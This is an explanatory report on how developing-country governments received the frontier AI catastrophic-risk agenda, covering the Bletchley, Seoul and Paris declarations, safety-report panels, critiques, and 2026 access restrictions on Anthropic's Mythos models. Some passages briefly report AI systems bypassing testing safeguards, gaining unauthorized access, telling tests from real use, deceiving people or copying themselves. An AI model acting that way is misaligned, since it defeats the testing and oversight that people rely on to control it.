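# How Global South governments have received the frontier AI catastrophic-risk agenda

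## What the frontier-risk agenda asks of governments that do not build frontier AI

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, a group of mostly rich states, initially led by the United Kingdom, has asked other governments to treat these models as a possible source of catastrophe and to help test, monitor and, if necessary, restrain them. These proposals make up the frontier-risk agenda. Nearly all governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean encountered it as users of the technology, with no frontier company at home to regulate, and their responses have varied.

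### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make these models by running enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a neural network, a program whose numerical settings ("weights") change during training to improve its outputs. The models can write, translate, program and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

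Definitions of frontier AI differ. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by governments that met in England in November 2023, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". California's law of September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) as part of an online archive of AI legislation, defines them as models that took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations to train. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, sets no figure and includes robots and agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps) built on frontier models. The choice of definition matters to countries that do not build frontier AI, because a training threshold covers only developers, while the wider definition could cover a bank or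 ministry that uses an agent.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that an AI system causes or enables death or disruption on a very large scale. Officials discuss three routes to it, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Deliberate misuse is the risk with the most evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In a competition to find flaws in real software, an AI agent identified 77% of the flaws, a skill that both attackers and defenders can use.

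Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to the end of 2025, judged that systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this, although models had become better at telling a test from real use. In September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by 22 leaders. They wrote that capable systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They named no incident, so readers cannot judge from the text alone how serious the episodes were.

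The case that AI could cause large accidents rests mostly on projection. Leading systems in 2025 still fabricated information and wrote flawed code, and agents made such errors harder to catch because they act before a person can step in. These everyday failures would become catastrophic only if they struck a system on which many lives depend, such as a power grid or hospital network.

Existential risk, a narrower idea than catastrophic risk, is the possibility that AI leads to human extinction or to humanity permanently losing control of its future. California's law sets a far lower threshold for catastrophe. It covers a single incident in which a frontier model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control, if the incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of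 damage to property. The governments at Bletchley wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and did not mention extinction. The World Internet Conference, however, puts catastrophic and existential risks under one heading. A minister who dismisses talk of human extinction may therefore be rejecting a claim that the text under discussion does not contain.

A country also does not need its own AI laboratory to suffer a catastrophe in the Californian sense. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) cites the 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which led to a national emergency and cost about 2.4% of a year's economic output. AI did not cause that attack, but the paper argues that AI could make such attacks more frequent and severe, and that states with few reserves would suffer most.

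Unlike catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias, fraud and job loss are already happening, mostly to people one at a time, and investigators can document them. The World Internet Conference finds that crime, false information and failures in critical systems have already done tangible damage, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The two categories overlap, since the same model can help both a fraudster and someone attacking a power grid, but the distinction affects what experts study. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio (2025) chaired, had sections on bias, privacy and the global divide in AI research and development. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier. It still covered fraud and the labour market but dropped the sections on bias, privacy and the global divide, leaving broader concerns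 to others, including a new United Nations scientific panel. The objection that catastrophic risk distracts from access and development grows out of this division.

### Who promotes the agenda and what they want

The British government gave the agenda its diplomatic form by calling the Bletchley summit. Its press release listed Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria among the countries endorsing the summit's declaration. The government also supplies much of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, which is led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated advisers to the 2026 edition. The advisers gave technical feedback but did not control the text.

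Some of the laboratories have taken part in the agenda. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, mostly without a legal requirement to do so. Philanthropists also fund the agenda, in part through the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns and makes grants. In *Statement*, written for the institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing that leaders made at the UN in September 2026 and pressed for practical steps. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety measures can keep up. Chinese institutions now take part too. Two of the three researchers who led the World Internet Conference's study work in Beijing, and the third works at Cambridge.

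The September 2026 Call says companies should be required to test models before release and should give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that regulators treat as a trigger for action.

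California's statute puts some of this into law. Developers with revenues above $500 million a year must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Californian officials may pass the reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the statute does not list foreign governments. If Kenyans or Indonesians used the model involved, their governments would have to rely on an anonymised annual summary, due from 2027, and on whatever the company chose to publish.

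Most of the agenda applies to companies and the states that host them. A government without frontier developers can offer its signature, its vote at the UN, reports of incidents on its territory, and perhaps an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced systems or studies their risks. In exchange, the Call promises countries in all regions access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", and says that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. It includes no funding or timetable for either promise.

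Even the modest items on that list are hard to deliver. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them fairly well supplied with policies and institutions but weak in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The Conference warns against using the sample to rank countries or draw conclusions about others.

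### Where frontier AI comes from

Training and running frontier models takes specialised chips, and the supply of that computing power, or "compute", largely determines who can build them. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs and production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. Ownership is similarly concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

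Compute for training alone is even more concentrated. Poleg's charts of Epoch AI's database of notable models show that, as of August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. These figures cover the models in that database, not everything a country spends on AI.

The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. China is a distant second in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the biggest American site.

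High costs keep most newcomers out of frontier AI development. A single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, equal to about 2% of US economic output. Many governments face more basic shortages, including limited internet access. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites 2024 figures showing that 27% of people in low-income countries had access to the internet. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than one person in ten uses AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than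 half the population in some other countries.

Wealthy countries can also be users rather than builders of frontier AI. In a snapshot from May 2025, Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, long strong in supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters. Poorer states differ in how little they have to bargain with. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that a few private companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, while states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and strategic supplies. Those powers give the EU or India more leverage than they give a country with a small market and no chips.

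### Which states belong to the Global South

"Global South" is a political term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. It has no official list of members. Okolo and Raji prefer "Global Majority", which they define as countries in those regions that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been treated as racial minorities. The two terms cover most of the same states, and neither has clear boundaries.

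China is the hardest to classify, because it calls itself a developing country and also builds frontier models. Okolo and Raji treat it as an exception to the concentration of AI resources in the West. Singapore and the Gulf monarchies are rich but belong to the Group of 77, the UN caucus of developing countries. The Carnegie Endowment describes Gulf states using energy and capital to attract AI developers. Türkiye belongs to NATO and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, but is poorer than most members of either.

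The number of Global South supporters depends on whether these cases are counted. Of the 22 signatories of the September 2026 Call, only the presidents of Kenya and South Africa represent countries that everyone would place in the Global South. Including Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates raises the number from two to seven, so advocates and critics of the agenda can each choose the count that suits them.

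### Four ways to respond to a non-binding text

Most of what governments have signed on frontier AI is non-binding. The UN's International Law Commission is working on a definition of such agreements. In June 2026 the chair of its drafting committee presented a provisional one (Fife 2026, *Non-legally binding international agreements*): a written agreement between states or international organisations that does not, as such, create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. Lawyers may still use such a text to help interpret a treaty, and it may have binding effects in a country's domestic law. But a government that signs a non-binding summit declaration and then does nothing is not, by that alone, in breach of international law.

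Signing therefore requires little of a government, and its position is hard to judge without looking at what else it said and did. Some governments endorse the agenda outright, accepting that frontier models may cause a catastrophe and that states should act on that risk. Others endorse the text but reinterpret "safety" to fit their own needs more closely. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, did this in his foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. He backed model testing and danger thresholds, then wrote that for India and the Global South safety is "closely tied to inclusion", and called fair access to compute and data essential.

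A government can also ignore the agenda, neither signing nor arguing. Outsiders cannot easily identify this response, because a state that nobody invited looks the same as one that stayed away. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that a hundred states were party to none of the seven most important international AI initiatives, but it is unclear from that number how many had the chance to join. Opposition is easier to identify because it takes a visible act, such as a vote against a resolution or a refusal with reasons. One likely reason for opposition is fear of gatekeeping, in which a few states or companies use safety rules to control who may build or use advanced AI. The same government may respond differently at different times or through different ministries.

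Officials commonly reinterpret international norms when they adopt them. They keep what fits their existing laws and priorities, drop the rest and add their own concerns, often in the original terms. The African Union's July 2024 AI strategy is an example from general AI regulation. Okolo and Raji note that it shares some language with the European Union's AI Act but sorts risks differently, into environmental, system-level and structural risks and risks to African values. The strategy includes unequal access to AI among the structural risks that governance is supposed to reduce.

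## The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris declarations and which developing countries signed them

Developing countries had their first chances to endorse a text on frontier AI at three summits between November 2023 and February 2025. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria signed the main text at each one. Brazil signed at Bletchley and Paris but not at Seoul, where ministers described in some detail what would make a model dangerous. The wording changed so much between summits that a signature at Paris is weak evidence of a government's view of catastrophic risk.

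### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The Bletchley Declaration names two sources of danger from frontier AI, which are deliberate misuse and models that act against their makers' intentions. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. But the warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" follows a passage that calls bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content "critically important" too, so a minister who cared mainly about present harms could sign without giving anything up.

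The signatories made modest promises. They resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, to build policies that might differ by country, and to support an international research network. They said the companies that develop the models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

The clause on development is weaker still. The signatories welcomed policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building", meaning money, training or equipment that lets a state develop, use or check AI systems itself. They named no donor and no sum. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement made a week later, reports that Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million in separate funding for AI projects across Africa. It also records that participants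 held "a range of views" on which risks should come first, and that many said inclusive AI must also be accessible, but it does not attribute these views to particular countries.

The UK Government lists 28 countries and the European Union as parties to the Bletchley Declaration. Eight are developing countries by almost any definition: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. The total rises to 13 if it includes China, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which are harder to classify.

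### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a short declaration and an annex on 21 May, and a larger group of ministers agreed a longer statement the next day. None of the eight developing countries from Bletchley was a party to the leaders' declaration. Later accounts often mention only that declaration. For example, *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Seoul 11 signatories, "mostly from the West", and omits the 27 countries that agreed the ministerial statement.

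The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) matters more here because it is the most specific of the summit texts on catastrophic risk. The ministers replaced the word "catastrophic" with "severe", but they gave examples of such risks. A model might be able to give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might have the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

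Ministers recognised a role in promoting outside evaluation of models "developed in our jurisdictions", which did not apply to countries without a frontier developer, such as Kenya and Indonesia. They also recognised a role in setting up frameworks for the risks of frontier models deployed and used in their countries, which applied to almost every country.

The statement also gave more space to development. Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024), published that week, welcomed the chance to move beyond "a narrow but important focus on safety". Ministers gave innovation and inclusivity their own sections, said that countries should share AI's benefits equitably, and committed to AI education and capacity-building. "Committed" is a stronger verb than Bletchley's "welcome", but again no budget came with it. The ministers also saw a need for joint research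 and training with developing countries "to enhance their capabilities in AI design, development and utilization". They wanted safety tests to take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, which matters in countries where people use models in languages that developers rarely test.

Brazil did not sign. It is not among the participating ministers' countries listed in the statement's opening paragraph, or among the signatories listed in the press release from the co-host, the UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China and Ireland, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, are also missing, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The number of developing countries stayed at eight because Mexico took Brazil's place.

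It is unclear why Brazil did not sign. The press release says that China attended in person and took part in the discussions, but does not say whether Brazil did. The UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), omits Brazil, but it also omits Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria, all of which signed. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) says that Seoul brought together the same 28 participants as Bletchley, which would include Brazil. That cannot be quite right, since Mexico signed at Seoul and was not one of the 28. Brazil may have objected to the text, sent nobody, or failed to clear the statement in time, so it would be a mistake to count the missing signature as a refusal.

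### Paris, February 2025

France chaired the third summit with India and renamed it the AI Action Summit. The summit's statement does not mention frontier models, severe or catastrophic harm, weapons, loss of human control, or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to discuss in France. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary commitments launched there. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were "the risks of AI to information integrity".

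The French presidency's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) makes access, jobs, the environment and avoiding market concentration its priorities, in place of catastrophic risk. It refers to an urgent need to help developing countries build AI capacity and cites the African Union's AI strategy. It also announces a platform for "public interest AI" to support work on data, models, audits, computing power and skills. Five of the platform's nine founding members are developing countries: Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Of the three declarations, it comes closest to what many Southern governments say they want from AI diplomacy.

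This doesn't show that those governments had the risk language removed. CSIS attributes the change of tone to President Emmanuel Macron, who wanted a summit about optimism and investment and used it to announce more than €109 billion for AI in France. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that existential risk was dismissed as science fiction from the opening address onwards. He also cites a report in *The Times* that the United States insisted on a text without existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations. The published statement mentions the last two, so the United States got at most part of what it reportedly asked for. Neither the United States nor Britain signed, in Britain's case partly because it thought the statement neglected "harder questions around national security".

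India is the only developing country that clearly took part in the preparations. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group of 29 states, companies and civil society organisations that met for seven months, led by an Indian and a French official. How much of the final wording came from India is unclear.

The Élysée lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories of the Paris declaration, and the English version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) gives the same list. CSIS counts 61 signatories. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that the French presidency had said more countries might join, which may explain the difference. Leaving aside the disputed cases, fifteen of the 58 are developing countries: Brazil, Cambodia, Chile, Djibouti,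 India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Thailand and Uruguay. The Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had joined both earlier texts but are not on the Paris list.

The host governments' own lists give this pattern for the five countries that later sections follow most closely:

| Country | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Paris statement (2025) |
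|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Signed | Not on the list | Signed |
| India | Signed | Signed | Signed; co-chaired the summit |
| Indonesia | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Kenya | Signed | Signed | Signed; founding member of the platform |
| Nigeria | Signed | Signed | Signed; founding member of the platform |

India was a founding member of the platform too. None of the five joined the leaders' declaration at Seoul.

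### Who received an invitation

A country could sign only if the host invited it. The summits have no membership list or application process, and each host has drawn up its own guest list. The British organisers wanted a small meeting at Bletchley. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, who helped to plan it, had announced a limit of about 100 people and "very tough decisions about invitations". The government said that it would bring together "a small number of countries" and others who had already thought about the subject. A critical post on an LSE blog quoted that sentence and concluded that representation had never been a goal.

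GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, summarised the arguments for keeping the group small in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written before the summit. The arguments were that small and similar groups agree faster, and that only the few countries that produce the most advanced AI may need to coordinate. As the title indicates, GovAI did not find these arguments decisive. The British list was fairly open by the standards of earlier AI forums such as the G7 and the OECD, since it included China and several countries far from the technological frontier.

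The Bletchley summit still left out most of the developing world. ESG Investor reported that Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states present, that Brazil and Chile were the only ones from South America, and that nobody came from Central America. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of confirmed attendees, includes no Caribbean or Pacific island government. It also omits South Africa, which UKTN (2023) had expected to attend. Only two of the 46 academic and civil society bodies on the list came from Africa or Latin America: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina.

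Velasco and colleagues describe two tiers among the countries that attended. At Bletchley, ministers from all the invited governments met on the first day and signed the declaration, while the leaders of a smaller group met on the second day and agreed a further statement on safety testing. The smaller group met again online for the leaders' session at Seoul. If its members were the parties to the Seoul leaders' declaration, it included no country from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The developing countries that signed at Bletchley therefore probably had no part in the leaders' talks on safety testing, although they had helped describe the danger.

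France took the opposite approach and drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Far more countries had participants there than signed, but the participants included companies, academics and campaigners as well as officials, so the gap does not mean that 40 governments refused to sign.

Just before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed settling membership with two tracks. A core group would handle advanced AI, choose future hosts and set the agenda, while a wider group would discuss AI in the public interest. Their provisional core has 16 members, including India, China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya or Nigeria. They admit that selective groups lose legitimacy, and they want the summits to include views from the Global South. But their criteria, such as national AI capability and jurisdiction over leading developers, would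 limit most developing countries to the discussion of benefits. That is a real drawback, because the risks in the Seoul statement, such as biological weapons, also threaten countries that don't build the models.

### What a signature committed a state to, and why governments signed

All three texts are non-binding, with no penalties, reporting requirements or body to check on the signatories. The closest they come to a deadline is the Seoul ministers' ambition to have threshold proposals before the French summit, and the Paris signatories did not comment when it passed. Most of the verbs describe attitudes ("affirm", "recognise", "welcome") or intentions ("plan to", "seek to"), and the Bletchley text lets each state classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

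Signing was cheap, then, and governments seldom explain a cheap signature. Their reasons are a matter of inference.

Of the reasons developing countries had to sign, access to later talks is the easiest to document. A government that came to Bletchley could nominate an expert to the scientific report the summit launched, and it stood a good chance of being invited to the next meeting. India gained the most, going from guest in 2023 to co-chair in 2025 and host in February 2026. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a turn towards a less Western-centric agenda. Diplomatic ties probably mattered as well. A government that refused a harmless text would have annoyed the host and gained little, and in 2023 the host, the UK, was also announcing aid for AI in Africa.

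Ministers could point to the development clauses at home as an achievement. The clauses grew stronger at each summit, from policies that "could help" at Bletchley to a named platform at Paris, and Southern governments may reasonably have seen signing as a way to keep strengthening them.

Some governments may have signed because they were worried about the risks. According to the British ministerial statement, demonstrations at Bletchley convinced attendees that misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were pressing problems. Britain organised the summit to produce that conclusion, so its account deserves some scepticism. Better evidence comes from governments that voluntarily went further, as Kenya's president did by signing the September 2026 Call.

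The sequence of declarations is a reason for caution in treating signatures as evidence of governments' views on risk. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophe, then the Seoul one, which defined severe risks, and then the Paris one, which mentioned neither. If the risk language had attracted them, they would probably have objected publicly when it disappeared. If they had disliked it, they could have stayed out of the Seoul declaration, as Brazil did for whatever reason. The wording on risk probably did not determine whether most of them signed.

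### Seats on the International AI Safety Report

Developing countries' most lasting gain from Bletchley was a role in the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain proposed it at the summit as a "State of the Science" report, and every country present welcomed the proposal. An interim version came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, just before the Paris summit.

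Governments take part in the International AI Safety Report through its Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the report's chair, Bengio. The panel's published list in July 2025 covered the 30 nations that Britain had invited to Bletchley, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. Brazil nominated André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a professor at the University of São Paulo's mathematics and computing institute, and Chile nominated the academic Raquel Pezoa. Panel members advise on the content and agree to promote the findings at home. For a country with few specialists in frontier AI, promoting the findings may matter as much as advising on the content, because it gives the government somebody who knows the evidence and can explain it.

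Panel seats went to the countries invited to Bletchley, so a 2023 decision about the size of that meeting determined who would advise on the science years later. A country that joined the series only in Paris gained no seat under that rule. Mexico has a panel member even though it appears on neither the attendance list nor the signatory list for Bletchley. Presumably Britain invited it and it did not come, so a country's absence from those lists does not always mean that it was excluded.

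The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared on 3 February 2026 and was meant to inform the New Delhi summit later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Governments' role hardly changed. Bengio and colleagues report that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a panel member, and that the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. The main change was the narrower scope of the second edition, which panel members from developing countries could comment on but not block.

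## The objection that catastrophic risk distracts from access and development

Signing the summit declarations required little of governments, but acting on them would take money and skilled staff, which many developing countries lack. Critics of the frontier-risk agenda therefore call catastrophic risk a distraction, an objection that includes four different claims. Some critics argue that work on speculative risks takes resources from present needs. Others argue that safety rules would preserve the lead of countries that already have the technology, that the people who create the risk also get to define it, or that the risk is remote for countries whose problem is too little AI. Speakers often conflate these claims, but a government could accept one and reject the rest, and each depends on different evidence.

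### Resources for present needs

The claim about displaced resources has three premises. Governments, donors and experts have limited money and time. Bias, fraud, job losses and poor access to AI do harm now, while a catastrophe may never come. Work on catastrophic risk draws on the same money and time as work on those problems.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, made a version of this argument a month before the New Delhi summit. It wrote that the formal commitments from the AI summits cover a narrow band of future risks and contain much less on labour, competition and children's safety online. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, an essay published after that summit, similarly argues that by the Seoul meeting the meaning of "safety" had narrowed to weapons and risk thresholds, and no longer included the idea that a state owes its people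 a duty of care.

The third premise is the doubtful one. In the same document, the Seoul ministers went further than Bletchley on both severe risk and development. AI Now itself observes that Bletchley's focus on existential risk set off a heated debate about existing harms, which suggests that attention to one subject can draw attention to the other. Development aid fell sharply in 2025, but Bot Populi attributes the fall to the change of government in the United States and a loss of trust between states. Neither essay identifies a grant or budget line that moved from access to catastrophic risk.

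The shift of attention from access and development to catastrophic risk is easier to see among experts, as in the narrower scope of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. It is also plausible in small governments, where the few officials who understand AI cannot attend every meeting.

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI by Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), concedes that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already take up much of these countries' attention and resources. It still argues for acting early, because a government can do little once the systems are in use. Users can get around a national block with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run the models may be abroad. The paper recommends that governments set up expert study groups on the most capable systems, include those systems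 in national AI policy, and form coalitions to press the companies and Western governments. These measures are fairly cheap, so each would take little money from schools or broadband.

Writing for the Brookings Institution, Wiaterek and colleagues go further and deny that safety and access compete. They argue that people adopt a technology when they trust it to work without hurting them, and that investors prefer predictable rules. Their main example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, whose security and institutional backing reassured users. They contrast it with the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which they describe as technology imported without regard for local risks. The plant cost more than $2 billion and never operated.

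Both examples are open to other readings. Bataan stayed shut partly because a new government judged it unsafe after the Chernobyl disaster, so one could also cite it as a case of safety concerns blocking a technology. M-PESA's security was the ordinary kind that any payment service needs, and its success is weak evidence about the value of testing models for help with biological weapons. If public trust in AI is already high across these countries, as the article notes, a lack of trust is probably not what holds adoption back. Abungu and colleagues treat the same high trust as a weakness, because trusting users are easier to manipulate. The Brookings argument is convincing for cybersecurity and for checks on AI tools that a government plans to use, but much less convincing for tests of frontier models.

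The critics also disagree about what the catastrophic-risk agenda distracts from. Many governments want more computing power and more models, but AI Now warns that an "access" agenda could leave a few large companies in control while everyone else becomes a customer. A ministry that uses the distraction argument to seek cheaper chips therefore has a different goal from AI Now.

### Rules that freeze the existing lead

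The fear of gatekeeping rests on the argument that latecomers would face limits that the leading countries did not. Those countries built their AI industries before any rules on catastrophic risk existed, and new rules could make advanced models more expensive to build or harder to obtain. If AI also brings economic and political power, the present gap could become permanent.

Bot Populi holds that most of the world cannot catch up and calls for digital sovereignty, meaning control over one's own data, infrastructure and rules. *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) argues for African AI that runs on a worker's own phone and that Washington cannot switch off by directive. Just Security, an American law and policy site, warns that releasing a dangerous model only to chosen partners concentrates responsibility in a few large companies and sets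 a precedent for later models.

An obvious reply is that the lead comes from chips, electricity, capital and skilled people, not from safety rules. Bot Populi itself puts Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity at less than 1%. A country with no large data centre would still have none if every safety rule disappeared. The essay calls for a binding global agreement and a precautionary approach to AI, with heavier duties for the powerful, rather than for the removal of safety rules.

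Most developers in poorer countries are also not trying to build frontier models. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes many African developers turning to open-weight models, which they can download, modify and run themselves. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has more than 150,000 derivatives on the main site for sharing models, and Google's models have about 83,000. The Ugandan language model Sunflower runs on Qwen. For newer work, its developer switched to Google's Gemma, which needs less computing power, fits on a phone and can handle speech, which helps where many people cannot read. A law with a high training-compute threshold, like California's, would not cover models of that size.

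The claim is stronger for rules that cover open weights. A company cannot recall published weights, so a regulator worried about misuse has a reason to block their release. As small models improve, some may acquire abilities that regulators now associate only with frontier models. A ban on releasing such models would then do the most harm to developers like Sunflower's, who depend on free downloads because they cannot afford to train a model from scratch.

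### Who could use the restricted models of 2026

Until 2026 this argument was mostly about possible future rules. Then, in early April, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

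Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project began with roughly 50 partners, which found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Most of the partners were American. India was not among the first countries to get access to the model, Mythos, and its government raised the matter with both Washington and Anthropic, according to Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026). British banks received the model at the end of April, according to Computer Weekly.

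On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to its Mythos model. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* list that names India, 13 wealthy countries and NATO. The list, which may be incomplete, includes no state in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos* cites sources who say fewer than ten Indian organisations received access. India was cautious as well as eager. Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears* reports that the country barred its banks from using the model.

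The exclusion initially affected rich countries as well as poor ones. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the initial group, according to S&P Global, so most American banks also started outside it. The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* reports that euro-area finance ministers demanded access after learning that no EU institution could see what the model was finding. Most of the wealthy countries left out in April had access by June, but India is the only developing country known to have gained it by then.

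In a second restriction, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fable 5 was an ordinary commercial product with hundreds of millions of users. Two weeks later, officials cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Washington then lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

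For nearly three weeks, a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta that had built a service on Fable 5 would have had to switch to another model, as would a ministry in Berlin or an American company. The episode is good evidence that users of closed models depend on decisions in Washington, but weak evidence that those decisions single out poor countries. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and nobody could switch off an open-weight model already running on a local machine.

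Some gaps in access had no stated link to safety. *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) reports that people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not officially use Claude until September 2026. The country's digital ministry credited the change to its own outreach to Anthropic. Neither the ministry nor Anthropic explained why Claude had been unavailable.

Governments left out of Glasswing could still benefit from it, because many of the partners maintain software that governments around the world use. A repair made in California also protects a treasury in Accra if somebody there installs the update. The scheme does less for software that a government commissioned for itself, such as a national tax system, because no outside vendor has a reason to scan it.

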